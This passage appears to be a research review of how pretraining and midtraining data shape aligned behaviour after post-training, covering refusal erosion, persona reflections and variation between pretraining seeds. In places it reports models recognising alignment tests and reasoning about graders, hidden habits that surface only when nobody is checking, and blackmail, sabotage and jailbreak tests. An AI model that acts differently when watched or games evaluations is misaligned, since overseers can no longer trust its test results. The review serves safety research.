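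In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) directly compared SFT and reinforcement learning. They trained a Gemma 4 model on documents about an invented world where AI clerks assign trading crews to voyages according to a charter that ignores cost. They then trained it on assignments in which the crew required by the charter was also the cheapest, so following the charter and minimizing cost led to the same choice. Finally, they tested it on assignments where the charter required a crew that was not the cheapest.

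After SFT, the model followed the charter at a rate 34% above a control model trained on unrelated documents. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the advantage was only 8%. When the model reasoned before answering, which is closer to OpenAI's setup, it started with a moderate advantage that shrank only slightly over 256 training steps. It often reasoned about the charter's rules, sometimes quoting them word for word, but then picked the cheaper crew. Reinforcement learning can therefore weaken the documents' effect on behavior while the model still remembers their content. A test that asked the model about the charter would miss the change. Most of these conditions have only one training run, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

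OpenAI also suggests that 340 million tokens may be too few. Tice and colleagues' late schedules used about 500 million, and their effects on multiple-choice answers survived SFT and DPO. In one of Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, training on 14 million tokens of stories significantly reduced misalignment on tests of blackmail and sabotage, although the model then went through only ordinary chat fine-tuning. So a small amount of text can influence complex behavior, at least before heavy reinforcement learning.

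More text may not help much if later training favors different behavior. Baines and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about the charter. After fine-tuning on 8,192 assignments that favored neither motive, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When they replaced 164 of those assignments with ones that favored profit, the rate fell to 13%. Such examples also weakened the charter's influence in models trained on up to a billion tokens about it. Reasoning data could contain a few examples that favor, for instance, finishing a task over reporting a problem, but OpenAI's experiment doesn't show whether its data did.

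### Salience and awareness of being tested

The aligned and misaligned documents discuss the same kinds of choice, and each document explains why the AI rejected the other action. Either set could therefore teach a model to notice when a situation involves deception or human oversight, whether the AI in them behaves well or badly. OpenAI suggests that noticing this helps a model learn good behavior more efficiently during reinforcement learning. That would explain why both versions matched or beat the baseline in chat, and why misaligned documents sometimes led to better behavior than aligned ones.

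Salience doesn't explain why the advantage over the baseline was absent in the agentic tests. The baseline also skipped a stage of training, so it differed from the other two versions in more than its exposure to AI safety. A fourth version, trained on 340 million tokens of stories about something else, would show whether the subject mattered or any extra training would have had the same effect. Baines and colleagues included a control of this kind.

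The models may also have behaved better because they recognized the tests. Documents about AI safety experiments could make tests easier to recognize, and so could reinforcement learning. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined part of the training of o3, a larger reasoning model, before it had any safety training. During that part, the share of alignment tests in which o3 wrote that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. If all three versions of the smaller model learned to recognize tests, they might give similar answers on tests and still differ in ordinary use.

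A model that recognizes a test may still misbehave, however. Later o3 checkpoints reasoned more about graders and hidden checks, but in many tests their rate of misaligned actions stayed high or rose. The midtraining experiment didn't measure whether the models recognized tests, but the team could search the three versions' written reasoning for signs of this and compare them.

The experiment's clearest comparison is between aligned and misaligned documents, because both had the same amount of text about the same kinds of scenario. Whether the AI in the documents was aligned or misaligned made little consistent difference in chat. The comparison with the baseline is weaker evidence for salience. OpenAI used only one amount of text and one reasoning pipeline. Scores from different points in reinforcement learning could show when a gap closed, but not whether it closed because of rewards for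 reasoning or because of further training of any kind.

The experiment compares interventions and does not test whether a base model's score predicts the finished model's behavior. Its results are still evidence against using the multiple-choice questions as the only safety measure for base models. Even among the finished models, the baseline scored better on these questions than the version trained on misaligned documents, yet that version did at least as well as the baseline on all seven chat tests. A base model's answers could therefore perfectly predict the assistant's answers to the same questions and still mislead a developer about how the assistant behaves in conversation.

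## When post-training must match the pretraining intervention

OpenAI's synthetic documents had little remaining effect after reasoning training. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, the models scored almost the same before post-training and very differently after it. But on one of the main tests, the difference appeared only when the post-training answers expressed the same character the team had written into the pretraining data.

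### Giving the assistant a voice in pretraining

The study starts from the idea that a base model learns to imitate many kinds of speaker, and that post-training assembles the assistant from a mixture of them. Minder and colleagues call the traits, values and style that stay the same across one speaker's texts a persona. They wanted the base model to know one well-defined persona before post-training began, and they added it to the pretraining data in four steps:

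1. The classifier that Maini and colleagues had built scored documents from Olmo 3's pretraining mix for harm, from 0 to 5.
2. The team selected every document that scored 3 or more, plus a random set of harmless documents with the same number of tokens. Together these were about 10% of all documents.
3. A Qwen model read each selected document up to a random point and wrote a short first-person reflection on it. It followed a constitution of 35 articles, on subjects such as honesty and harm, and cited the articles that applied.
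4. The team inserted the reflection at that point, after a special token that would later introduce the assistant's answers in chat.

The reflections averaged 53 tokens and made up 0.55% of the training text. The model couldn't use a reflection to predict the rest of the document, so it learned the same things from the web text as before.

Minder and colleagues compared five models with 3 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens:

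- The ordinary model saw no reflections.
- The filtered model saw none either, and training ignored its predictions on the documents that scored 3 or more.
- The early model saw the reflections throughout pretraining.
- The late model saw them only in midtraining, which replaced the last tenth of the run.
- The early-and-late model saw every reflection at both times.

They also trained a smaller set of models, with 1.7 billion parameters each, on 100 billion tokens. All the models then went through SFT on 300,000 short conversations, a tenth of them with safety prompts. The Qwen model that had written the reflections also wrote the answers, again following the constitution and citing its articles. Post-training did not include DPO or reinforcement learning.

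The early and late models learned from the same reflections, so comparing them separates the effect of timing from the effect of amount better than the earlier experiments by Korbak, Sam and Tice and their colleagues did. However, the late model's midtraining took nearly three times as many training steps as the stage it replaced, and it happened while the learning rate was falling to zero. The filtered model is a weaker control because the filter discarded a lot of ordinary text. When Claude Opus 4.6 checked 975 documents with the top harm score, it agreed with that score for 2.7% of them and judged 61% harmless.

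### Early for values, late for refusals

One test had 678 questions about everyday situations, each with four possible actions, only one of which follows the constitution. In one question, the organizer of a voluntary composting program wants more households to join. The correct choice is to publish the data on landfill savings and let people decide, and one wrong choice is to enroll everybody who doesn't opt out.

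Another test gave the model dilemmas with two options and counted how often it preferred a risky action. In one, an AI finds fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and can report them or hide them to keep the drug available. The training data did not target these scenarios. The last test measured attack success rates on eight sets of harmful requests, most with some form of jailbreak. On most sets, an attack counted as successful if any of five sampled answers was harmful.

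After post-training, the early 3B model got 66.7% of the constitution questions right, compared with 55.2% for the ordinary model. On the dilemmas, the early model preferred the risky action 18.2 percentage points less often than the ordinary model. The late model did little better than the ordinary one on the constitution questions and no better on the dilemmas. The early models also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the other three put learning and creativity first.

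The models ranked differently under attack. All the models with reflections resisted attacks better than the two without, but the late and early-and-late models did best. Attacks succeeded against the early-and-late model 12% of the time. Minder and colleagues suggest that recent exposure to the reflections strengthens the refusals that a model learns in post-training. The models refused harmless requests at similar rates, so the improvement didn't come from refusing more requests overall.

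In the team's earlier blog post, also called *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, which covered only the 1.7B models, the early model also resisted attacks best. Attacks succeeded against it 1.7% of the time, 63% less often than against the ordinary model. A reader pointed out that the margins of error overlapped and that much of the early model's lead over the late model came from a single test, where attacks succeeded 0% of the time against the early model and 6% against the late one. The team agreed that the tests were close to saturated. On the full paper's eight sets of attacks, the late model matched or slightly beat the early one at both sizes.

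The results on values also need some caution. When Minder and colleagues asked these small models to answer with a letter, the models picked the first option about 95% of the time, so the team showed each option in every position and added up the probabilities. The resulting scores measure which action a model leans toward, not what it would do in a conversation. The advantage also didn't hold in every category. The ordinary model was the least misaligned of the five on dilemmas about resisting human correction, arguably the most worrying category.

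### Small models missed most of the effect

The table gives the early model's advantage in percentage points at the two sizes. The hard questions are the 217 constitution questions that a small reference model usually got wrong.

| Test | Over the late model: 1.7B | Over the late model: 3B | Over the ordinary model: 1.7B | Over the ordinary model: 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices in dilemmas | 4 | 19 | 2 | 18 |
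| Hard constitution questions | 7 | 14 | 6 | 18 |

A developer who tried the reflections on 1.7B models first would have concluded that an early start barely affects risky choices. Tiny proxy models can therefore mislead developers who use them to choose training data, even if the developers post-train the proxies before testing them. However, the larger models were also trained on five times as many tokens, and each recipe had only one run at each size, so the results from two sizes are weak evidence of how the advantage of an early start would grow in even larger models.

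### What the base scores showed

Minder and colleagues also ran the constitution questions and the dilemmas on the base models, as plain text. At the end of pretraining, the early model got 52.1% of the constitution questions right and the ordinary model 49.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.23). The two had been nearly indistinguishable throughout the run. The next table compares the gaps between the two models before and after post-training.

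| Test | Base gap | Gap after post-training | Gap retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitution questions | 2.8 | 11.5 | 4.1 |
| Risky choices in dilemmas | 2.8 | 18.2 | 6.5 |

Gap retention is unreliable when the base gap is this small, and the prompts changed from plain text to chat format between the two measurements. Still, a developer could not reasonably have predicted gaps of 11 and 18 points from the base scores. The dilemmas did at least predict the direction of the gaps, since the early model consistently scored better than the ordinary one across checkpoints, by 3.9 points on average.

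The base scores were also most sensitive to midtraining, which made them a misleading guide to behavior after post-training. Midtraining lowered the early-and-late model's rate of risky choices from 67.1% to 56.9% before any post-training. A developer comparing base models on the dilemmas would have picked that model and dismissed the early one as hardly different from a model with ordinary pretraining. Tice and colleagues had seen the same mismatch with documents added late in training.

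### Changing only the answers

The post-training described so far suited the reflections unusually well. To test how much this mattered, Minder and colleagues post-trained the same base models on the same prompts, but with the original answers from the public datasets. They expected these answers to weaken persona binding, their term for the link between the assistant and the persona from pretraining.

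They measured binding by how much more the early model gained from the matched answers than the ordinary model did. Let *E* and *O* be the scores of the early and ordinary models (higher is better), with m for matched answers and s for answers from the source datasets. Then

(*E*<sub>m</sub> − *E*<sub>s</sub>) − (*O*<sub>m</sub> − *O*<sub>s</sub>) = (*E*<sub>m</sub> − *O*<sub>m</sub>) − (*E*<sub>s</sub> − *O*<sub>s</sub>)

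The right side is how much the gap between the two models changes when only the pipeline changes. For instance, if matched answers improved the early model by 20 points and the ordinary one by 5, the gap would grow by 15.

The early model had an advantage on the dilemmas only with the matched answers. The early-and-late model showed the same pattern. The late model behaved like the ordinary one, although it had learned from the same reflections as the early model. Binding made much less difference to the gaps on the constitution questions and the attacks. The paper shows most of these scores only in plots.

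For attacks, the choice of answers mattered more than the choice of base model. The early-and-late model's attack success rate was 39% with the source answers and 12% with the matched ones. Among the five 1.7B models, the rates ranged from 35.1% to 43.7% with the source answers and from 13.9% to 19.4% with the matched ones, so even the worst base model with matched answers had a much lower rate than the best one with source answers. Matched answers reduced the spread between base models from 8.6 points to 5.5, but the ratio of the highest rate to the lowest grew from 1.2 to 1.4.

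Minder and colleagues also checked whether the special token that introduces the assistant caused the binding. It had only a small effect, so the binding must have come mostly from the content or style of the answers. The experiment can't separate these two, because the same Qwen model wrote both the matched answers and the reflections, using the same constitution. A third set of answers, from the same model without the constitution, would show whether the base model's values surface because the answers express them or because the prose sounds familiar.

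The amount of safety data had little effect on whether post-training brought out a difference between base models. The team varied the share of safety prompts from 0 to 60%, always with matched answers, and the early models kept their lead on values throughout. Attack success fell sharply with the first 5% and only slightly after that. So a developer could not use the amount of safety data in a pipeline to predict whether it will bring out such a difference.

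Minder and colleagues' results support the claim that one fairly small round of SFT could bring out values in some base models that it could not produce in others. They conclude more broadly that post-training can't install values a model didn't learn in pretraining. That goes further than their evidence, since they tried only this one round and the matched answers improved the ordinary model too.

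The post-training pipeline also changed how Maini and colleagues' safety-pretrained base model behaved. With its own instruction tuning, the model resisted attacks better than the new 1.7B models but refused 33.2% of harmless requests that sounded sensitive. With the matched answers, it refused only 17.3% of them, but attacks succeeded more often.

This dependence is a problem for a developer who releases a base model's weights. The developer could test the base model with a matched post-training pipeline, see a large improvement on the dilemmas, and release the model to users who never get that improvement because their own post-training answers don't resemble the reflections.

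### Values outlasted refusals

The early models' lead on values also held up better than their resistance to attack. The team replaced the chat format with a plain list of questions and answers, and separately removed from the weights the direction that produces refusals. Each change broke refusals in every model, most of all in those pretrained with reflections, but the early models stayed ahead on values both times.

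Training the finished assistants on 60,000 chemistry examples had a similar effect. Scores on values fell for all the models, though the early-start models still scored best. Compliance with plainly worded harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and starting early gave no clear protection against this. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples brought compliance back to about 2% for every model.

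### What post-training leaves open

For each of five articles in the constitution, Minder and colleagues also deleted every SFT example that cited it, then asked the assistant questions that would normally lead it to cite that article. The ordinary model never cited the missing article. The early model did, but only 21% as often as after full SFT. Some of what it learned in pretraining therefore reached the assistant without SFT demonstrations, though citing an article is easier than following it.

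So base models may differ most visibly where the post-training data leave a choice open. Baines and colleagues tested this with their trading crews. Their work builds on *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), which they credit with first showing that midtraining on a written specification can change how a model generalizes from later fine-tuning. The GLM-4.5-Air model that followed the charter 90% of the time had a counterpart trained on documents about clerks who maximize profit. After the same fine-tuning, which favored neither motive, the counterpart chose the most profitable crew 92% of the time.

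A few contrary fine-tuning examples also weakened the profit model's motive, as they had the charter model's. When 2% of the profit model's fine-tuning examples favored the charter, it made the profit-seeking choice 46% of the time, down from 92%. Routine chat tests could miss such a change, because the charter model discussed and endorsed the charter about equally often whether or not its fine-tuning had included contrary examples.

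Leaving a rule out of the fine-tuning data reduced compliance with it, but less than contradicting the rule did. Baines and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples that illustrated five of the charter's seven rules. All the models learned those five, including control models that had not been trained on documents about the charter. On the other two rules, midtraining on the charter raised compliance from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in Gemma 3 27B. The benefit was smaller when the midtraining documents described these two rules without worked examples.

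A separate experiment midtrained models on documents about an invented version of Python, then fine-tuned them on only four of its eight special rules. At every model size, the models used the other four rules less and less as fine-tuning continued. A test of those four rules just after midtraining would have overestimated how often the finished model applied them, even though the fine-tuning data contained no instruction to stop using them.

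## Models that look alike after fine-tuning and then diverge

In Maini and colleagues' study, fine-tuning on mathematics reopened a gap between the assistants that their base models had already shown. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) reports a divergence that was harder to foresee. Its models scored almost the same after SFT, but some lost their refusals much faster than others during identical further training unrelated to safety.

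### Six endings for one pretraining run

Lu and colleagues started from an early checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B, a one-billion-parameter predecessor of Olmo 3, after about 49 billion tokens of pretraining. They made six branches by training it on 500 million more tokens from one of these sources:

- educational web pages (the web branch)
- web pages selected by a different filter, called DCLM
- prose about how people and AI models ought to behave (the normative branch)
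- harmful scenarios with unsafe draft answers and critiques of them (the safety branch)
- mathematical web pages
- synthetic educational text

Every branch then went through the same SFT on 100,000 examples, some of which taught refusal, and the same DPO on 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, the general dataset that Li and colleagues also used. The team ran both stages with three random seeds.

They tested refusal on harmful requests from AdvBench, BeaverTails and XSTest, counting a reply as a refusal if its first 300 characters contained one of ten phrases such as "I'm sorry". If *R*<sub>b</sub> is the percentage of requests in test *b* that a model refuses, the refusal erosion of branch *c* is

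*E*<sub>b</sub>(*c*) = *R*<sub>b</sub>(*c* after SFT) − *R*<sub>b</sub>(*c* after the next stage)

and its protection is how much less it loses than the web branch:

*P*<sub>b</sub>(*c*) = *E*<sub>b</sub>(web) − *E*<sub>b</sub>(*c*)

Averaged over the three tests, the web branch refused 89.5% of requests after SFT and about 57% after DPO, a drop of 32.2 points. The safety branch fell 24.0 points, from 88.2% to about 64%. Its drop was 8.2 points smaller, although it had started 1.3 points lower.

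| Test | Erosion, web branch | Erosion, safety branch | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 | 5.2 |
| XSTest (unsafe requests) | 51.9 | 35.7 | 16.2 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 | 8.2 |

About two thirds of the average protection comes from XSTest, which has only 200 unsafe requests. DPO did far more damage to both branches than the choice of final text prevented. Olmo 3's 32B chat model lost only about three points on its own safety score during DPO, so there would be much less safety loss to prevent in a pipeline like that.

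### Reinforcement learning and a second model family

Lu and colleagues also took the web and safety branches after SFT and trained them with reinforcement learning instead of DPO, rewarding them only for correctly finding the greatest common divisor of two integers. Both branches learned the task about equally well, reaching 59.4% and 58.7% accuracy, but the web branch's refusal rate fell 16.9 points and the safety branch's fell 6.1. After training on another arithmetic task, the drops were 18.2 and 10.5 points.

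The team repeated the DPO experiment with Pythia-1B, an unrelated model, from a checkpoint at about 50 billion tokens. The web version's refusal rate fell 25.3 points, from 84.3% to 59.0%, and the safety version's fell 10.5 points, from 79.6% to 69.1%. The safety version had fewer refusals to lose, but that can't explain much of the difference, because it lost 13% of them while the web version lost 30% of its own.

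The Pythia result also makes it less likely that the OLMo result was luck, because it shows the same direction in a second model family. This matters because the three seeds cover SFT, DPO and testing, but Lu and colleagues don't report repeating the 500 million tokens of pretraining for each branch.

### What the controls rule out

Most kinds of extra training without safety data did little to protect refusals. A model that skipped the final 500 million tokens lost 37.8 points, slightly more than the branch that continued on ordinary web pages. The DCLM and mathematics branches lost about as much as the web branch or more, and the normative branch had no consistent advantage. Synthetic educational text was an exception. It protected refusals on XSTest and BeaverTails but only weakly on AdvBench, and after DPO this branch's overall refusal rate did not differ significantly from the safety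 branch's. Nobody has explained why educational text has this effect.

The normative text contained more refusal phrases than the safety corpus but gave little protection, so the safety branch had not simply memorized those phrases. The safety corpus had only 219 million distinct tokens, and the main run went through it 2.3 times. A single pass gave most of the same protection, so the effect did not depend mainly on repetition.

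Two further branches trained on both the DCLM text and the safety text, 500 million tokens of each, in opposite orders. Average erosion was about 21 points when the safety text came last and about 36 when it came first, which was no better than with web text alone. Minder and colleagues' late reflections had also helped refusals more than their early ones.

The safety corpus drew on the same source as BeaverTails, and 196 of the 1,000 BeaverTails requests overlapped with the corpus. Lu and colleagues removed these, along with the few overlapping requests in the other tests, before calculating the figures in the table. They also scored new replies with WildGuard, which classifies refusals by meaning rather than wording. Across five tests, protection averaged 8.2 points with WildGuard and 9.3 with the list of phrases.

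WildGuard's ratings showed at most a weak difference in harmfulness between the two branches' output. The safety branch had kept a general tendency to refuse, and it refused more harmless requests too. In the Pythia models, however, the two branches refused harmless requests at nearly equal rates (37.8% and 37.7%), so a branch that refuses more harmful requests doesn't always refuse more harmless ones.

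### Why a longer pretraining run weakens the effect

The 500 million tokens were about 1% of the training before them. When Lu and colleagues used the same amount of text on later OLMo checkpoints, the protection shrank. These figures include the overlapping requests, so the first is higher than 8.2.

| Tokens before the final window | Window as a share of earlier training | Average protection |
|---|---|---|
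| 49 billion | 1.02% | 9.1 |
| 504 billion | 0.099% | 3.0 |
| 4 trillion | 0.0125% | about 0.5 |

The middle figure varied so much between seeds (a standard deviation of 4.5) that it could be zero. Shrinking the window at the 49-billion-token checkpoint had a similar effect. The branches still differed clearly with 50 million tokens but hardly at all with 5 million.

The likely reason is that a fixed amount of new text changes a model less when the model has already learned from much more, which fits Ji and colleagues' compression argument. But the later checkpoints may also have had less erosion to prevent. After DPO, the web branch from the 4-trillion-token checkpoint still refused 99.7% of AdvBench requests, 70.9% of BeaverTails requests and 84.7% of XSTest requests. That averages 85%, so it can't have lost more than 15 points. The smaller windows avoid this problem but also reduce the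 total amount of safety text, so neither test isolates the ratio.

A final stage about 1% the size of pretraining isn't unusual. Olmo 3's midtraining is nearly 2%. However, 1% of 5.9 trillion tokens is 59 billion, about 270 times as much distinct safety text as Lu and colleagues had. Maini and colleagues produced more than that by rewriting, so a developer could make enough, but ordinary midtraining wouldn't have this effect by accident if only a small share of it were safety text.

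### What the matched scores missed

After SFT, a developer would have had no reason to prefer the safety branch. It refused slightly less and scored about a point lower on four tests of ability. The important difference was how each branch would respond to more training, which a score from one checkpoint doesn't measure.

The same thing happens with abilities. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) mixed music data into the pretraining of some small models, then trained all of them on music until they stopped improving. The models ended up almost equally good at predicting music data, but those with more music in pretraining forgot less of it after further training on chemistry. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) found that mathematics scores after SFT explained only 43% of the variation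 in scores after reinforcement learning in one set of Llama 3 8B models.

Feng and colleagues' advice to expose models early need not conflict with Lu and colleagues' finding that safety text must come last, because the two experiments scheduled their data differently. Feng and colleagues mixed the music data into pretraining instead of confining it to an early block, then trained the models on the same data again in post-training. Lu and colleagues followed their early safety text with 500 million tokens that contained none.

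Averages can also hide differences between models. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) gave models 240 short moral accounts, each with a verdict already filled in, and then had a user push back. Assistants trained from the same base by different routes gave in on different accounts, even when they gave in about equally often overall. Lu and colleagues' branches may also have refused different requests after SFT, or refused the same ones with different confidence. The team always took the most probable next token, which hides differences in confidence. Measuring the probability of a refusal might have separated the branches before DPO began.

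### Would a score from before post-training have caught it?

Lu and colleagues report no behavioral scores for the branches before SFT, so it isn't known whether the base models already behaved differently. The usual tests might have ranked them incorrectly. The safety text contains unsafe drafts, so a base model trained on it could be more likely to continue a harmful passage. The normative branch could have scored higher on a test for refusal phrases. After SFT, Lu and colleagues projected the models' activations onto a refusal direction, but this didn't cleanly separate the web and safety branches.

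Huang and Cai found that behavioral scores of base models can be poor predictors of sycophancy after post-training. They tried to predict which accounts would sway a finished assistant, after allowing for how often a model changed its verdict without pressure. Among assistants that had gone through SFT and DPO, the base model's behavior removed at most 15% of the remaining error, while the assistant's own DPO checkpoint removed 73% to 98%. Among five assistants trained by reinforcement learning alone, the base model's behavior removed 33% to 94%. This suggests that SFT and DPO largely determined which accounts swayed the other assistants.

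A more promising measure is how well the base model already predicts the answers that SFT will teach. Feng and colleagues took the public 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 after SFT, trained it further on chemistry, and measured its forgetting on 50,000 of its SFT examples. It forgot least about the examples its base model had predicted best. Among examples that the SFT model predicted equally well, it forgot about a quarter as much on those the base model had predicted better. A developer could calculate each base model's loss on the refusals in the SFT data with little compute. But Feng and colleagues compared examples within one model, and nobody has tested whether this loss would have ranked Lu and colleagues' six branches correctly.

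Another candidate is sensitivity to small changes in the weights. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, made two versions of a fully pretrained OLMo-2-1B that scored 43.2 and 42.9 on a set of ability tests. The second came from a training method that favors weights where small changes do little harm. After fine-tuning on mathematics, its scores fell 31% less. Their explanation uses an approximation for the damage that fine-tuning does to a model's predictions:

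rise in loss ≈ ½ × ‖Δ‖² × *κ*

Here ‖Δ‖ is how far fine-tuning moves the weights, and *κ* is how sharply the loss curves in that direction. The damage is proportional to the curvature and to the square of the distance. In Lu and colleagues' models, DPO moved the weights of the web and safety branches by almost exactly the same relative amount, about 0.17%, so distance can't explain the difference in erosion, though curvature might.

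A developer can estimate this sensitivity before any post-training by adding random noise to the weights and measuring how much worse the model predicts text. In Watts and colleagues' smaller models, the training methods that reduced forgetting also made the models more robust to noise. However, the test measures the loss of general abilities that a base model already has. Lu and colleagues' models learned to refuse during SFT, so a developer could run a noise test of refusal only after SFT.

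### Using a short round of training as the test

Running a small part of the later training may predict its outcome better than any of these scores. In Feng and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter models, the ranking of training recipes was clear early in the final fine-tuning and stayed the same to the end. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) reports a similar finding for reinforcement learning. One existing post-trained version of the same base model was a better predictor of which problems a new run would improve than the best signal from the base model itself. Kang and colleagues caution that the model that improves fastest early in reinforcement learning may not finish best.

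In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into an audit. They built pairs of models in which one had a hidden bad habit, such as ignoring flaws in a user's reasoning, that appeared only when the prompt implied nobody was checking. Ten kinds of prompt attack failed to distinguish the models in each pair. When they fine-tuned both models on open examples of the habit, updating only 5% of the parameters, the model that already had the habit learned it faster. This difference disappeared if they updated too many parameters, because both models learned the habit, or too few, because neither did. The same procedure could compare how quickly Lu and colleagues' branches learn to comply with harmful requests, though Kane and colleagues tested assistants rather than base models.

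Such a trial has to resemble the training that will follow. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about invented characters, including one who explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships. Afterward the models never discouraged friendships in the tests, but they began to when the team fine-tuned them only on the duck's way of explaining science. Across three characters and two models, the behavior left out of fine-tuning appeared in 23% to 93% of answers. When the team instructed one model to talk like the duck, it discouraged friendships 45% of the time, so a prompt could have exposed the problem without any fine-tuning. But when the team fine-tuned the same model to explain science like a teacher, it never discouraged friendships, so a developer who had chosen that style for the trial would have missed the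 problem.

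## How much varies between pretraining runs on the same data

Most of the studies so far trained one base model per condition, because repeating a pretraining run is expensive. A difference between two such models may come from their data or from chance. A number called the pretraining seed determines a run's random initial weights and the random order of its data, so changing the seed produces a different model from the same data.

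### Bias and ability across seeds

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, trained BERT 25 times on the same text with different seeds, then trained a coreference system on top of each model. The systems' accuracy hardly varied (62.6%, give or take 1.2 points), but their gender bias scores ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. The score is the correlation, across 60 occupations, between a system's bias and the real gender balance of the occupation.

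A spread this wide can hide the effect of an intervention or make one appear where there is none. Sellam and colleagues continued training each model on text with randomly swapped gendered pronouns, which lowered the average bias score from 0.42 to 0.26. The treated models scored from 0.0 to 0.4, so comparing one of them with an unrelated untreated model could have suggested that the treatment increased bias. The effect was clear because they could compare each treated model with its own untreated version. They also pretrained 25 new models entirely on the swapped text. These averaged 0.19, but even with 25 runs on each side, the extra improvement could have been chance (*p* = 0.13).

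Generative models also tend to be consistent between runs on average but not in detail. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy was generally consistent, except in two runs of the largest model whose loss had spiked during training. But runs of the same size agreed only moderately on individual multiple-choice answers (Cohen's kappa was about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Gender bias scores varied widely, which van der Wal and colleagues attribute to unreliable bias tests rather than real differences between the models. They tested only base models, so their results don't show how much post-trained models would differ.

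### Testing 150 assistants

Chang and colleagues measured this variation for refusals. They used 75 base models from DataDecide, a public collection of models pretrained on 25 data recipes, each a set of sources with its own filtering and mixing. Each recipe had three pretraining runs of 100 billion tokens with different seeds. They post-trained each base model twice, using the same SFT, which included 110,800 safety examples, and the same DPO, and changing only the order of the examples. This produced 150 assistants with a billion parameters each.

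They then collected 20 responses from each assistant to each of 3,212 harmful requests worded to get around refusals. A model's compliance rate on a prompt is the share of its coherent responses that a classifier, WildGuard, did not label as refusals. One response per prompt would have been too few, because an assistant can refuse a prompt in one sample and comply in another. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested four assistants with 20 combinations of sampling settings and found that the decision to refuse changed at least once on 18% to 28% of harmful prompts.

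To compare two assistants, Chang and colleagues correlated their compliance rates across the prompts. Even 20 responses leave some noise, which would keep two identical models from correlating perfectly, so they applied a standard correction:

corrected correlation = *r* / √(*ρ*<sub>a</sub> × *ρ*<sub>b</sub>)

Here *r* is the raw correlation, and each *ρ* is a model's reliability, estimated from how well two halves of its responses agree. For example, if the raw correlation is 0.930 and both reliabilities are 0.945, the corrected correlation is 0.984.

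The table gives the average corrected correlation for each kind of pair. The last column covers the prompts on which one assistant complied at least 90% of the time and gives the share on which the other did too.

| The two assistants share | Corrected correlation | Shared high-compliance prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The same base model | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| The same data, but not the same run | 0.811 | 60.9% |
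| Neither data nor run | 0.779 | 58.7% |

A new pretraining run on the same data lowered the correlation by 0.173. Changing the data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. For all 25 recipes, the correlation was highest for pairs from the same run, lower for pairs from different runs on the same data, and lowest for pairs from runs on different data. The drop from a new run was slightly larger in the smaller models, which were tested for one recipe: 0.204 with 150 million parameters and 0.211 with 300 million.

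Models from different runs still agreed on a lot, partly because some prompts are harder than others for any model to refuse. For the 1,212 prompts that each combined one of 300 requests with one of 91 wordings, the team subtracted the average effect of each request and each wording. After that, the correlation was 0.946 between assistants with the same base model, 0.421 between assistants whose base models came from different runs on the same data, and 0.365 between assistants whose base models were trained on different data.

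The classifier's errors can't easily explain the result. WildGuard counted many refusals as compliance, and two assistants with the same base model might share such errors because they write similar answers. Two of the researchers therefore labeled 1,200 responses from four assistants by hand. With these labels and no noise correction, sharing a base model still raised the correlation by 0.156, though the 95% interval was wide (0.036 to 0.294).

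### How often the models complied

The overall attack success rate depended much more on the data. Chang and colleagues divided its variance across the 150 assistants into three parts.

| Source of variation | Share of variance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Data recipe | 49% | 12% to 70% |
| Pretraining run within a recipe | 32% | 16% to 59% |
| Post-training seed | 19% | 11% to 37% |

The intervals are so wide that the data recipe may matter more or less than the run. The shares also depend on the classifier. When a second classifier, Qwen3Guard, labeled the responses, the recipe's share fell to 23% and the run's rose to 49%. On harmless requests, where a refusal is a mistake, the run accounted for 72% of the variance and the recipe for 12%.

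The recipes were variations on general web text, such as one corpus with and without its Reddit posts. They were not chosen to make models safer or less safe, so a deliberate intervention like Maini and colleagues' refusal dialogues could account for more of the variance. The recipes' average rates were fairly close, from about 25% to 35% after the team adjusted for the classifier's tendency to overcount compliance.

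The data can affect the overall rate this much and the pattern across prompts so little because a correlation ignores each model's average. Suppose an assistant complies with four prompts 80%, 60%, 20% and 0% of the time, and another run on the same data gives 60%, 80%, 0% and 20%. Both average 40%, but they correlate at only 0.8 because they fail on somewhat different prompts. A third assistant, trained on worse data, gives 90%, 70%, 30% and 10%. It averages 50% but correlates perfectly with the first. In Chang and colleagues' models, changing the data shifted the average more than changing the run did, but it had less effect on which prompts got more compliance than others.

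The pattern of compliance rates was distinctive enough to identify a pretraining run. The team matched each base model's second assistant to the first assistant with the most similar compliance rates, and found the right base model among the 75 every time. When they left a run out of the comparison set and tried to identify its recipe, they were right for 24 of 50 assistants (48%), compared with the 4% expected from guessing.

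### Repeating a run from its own seed

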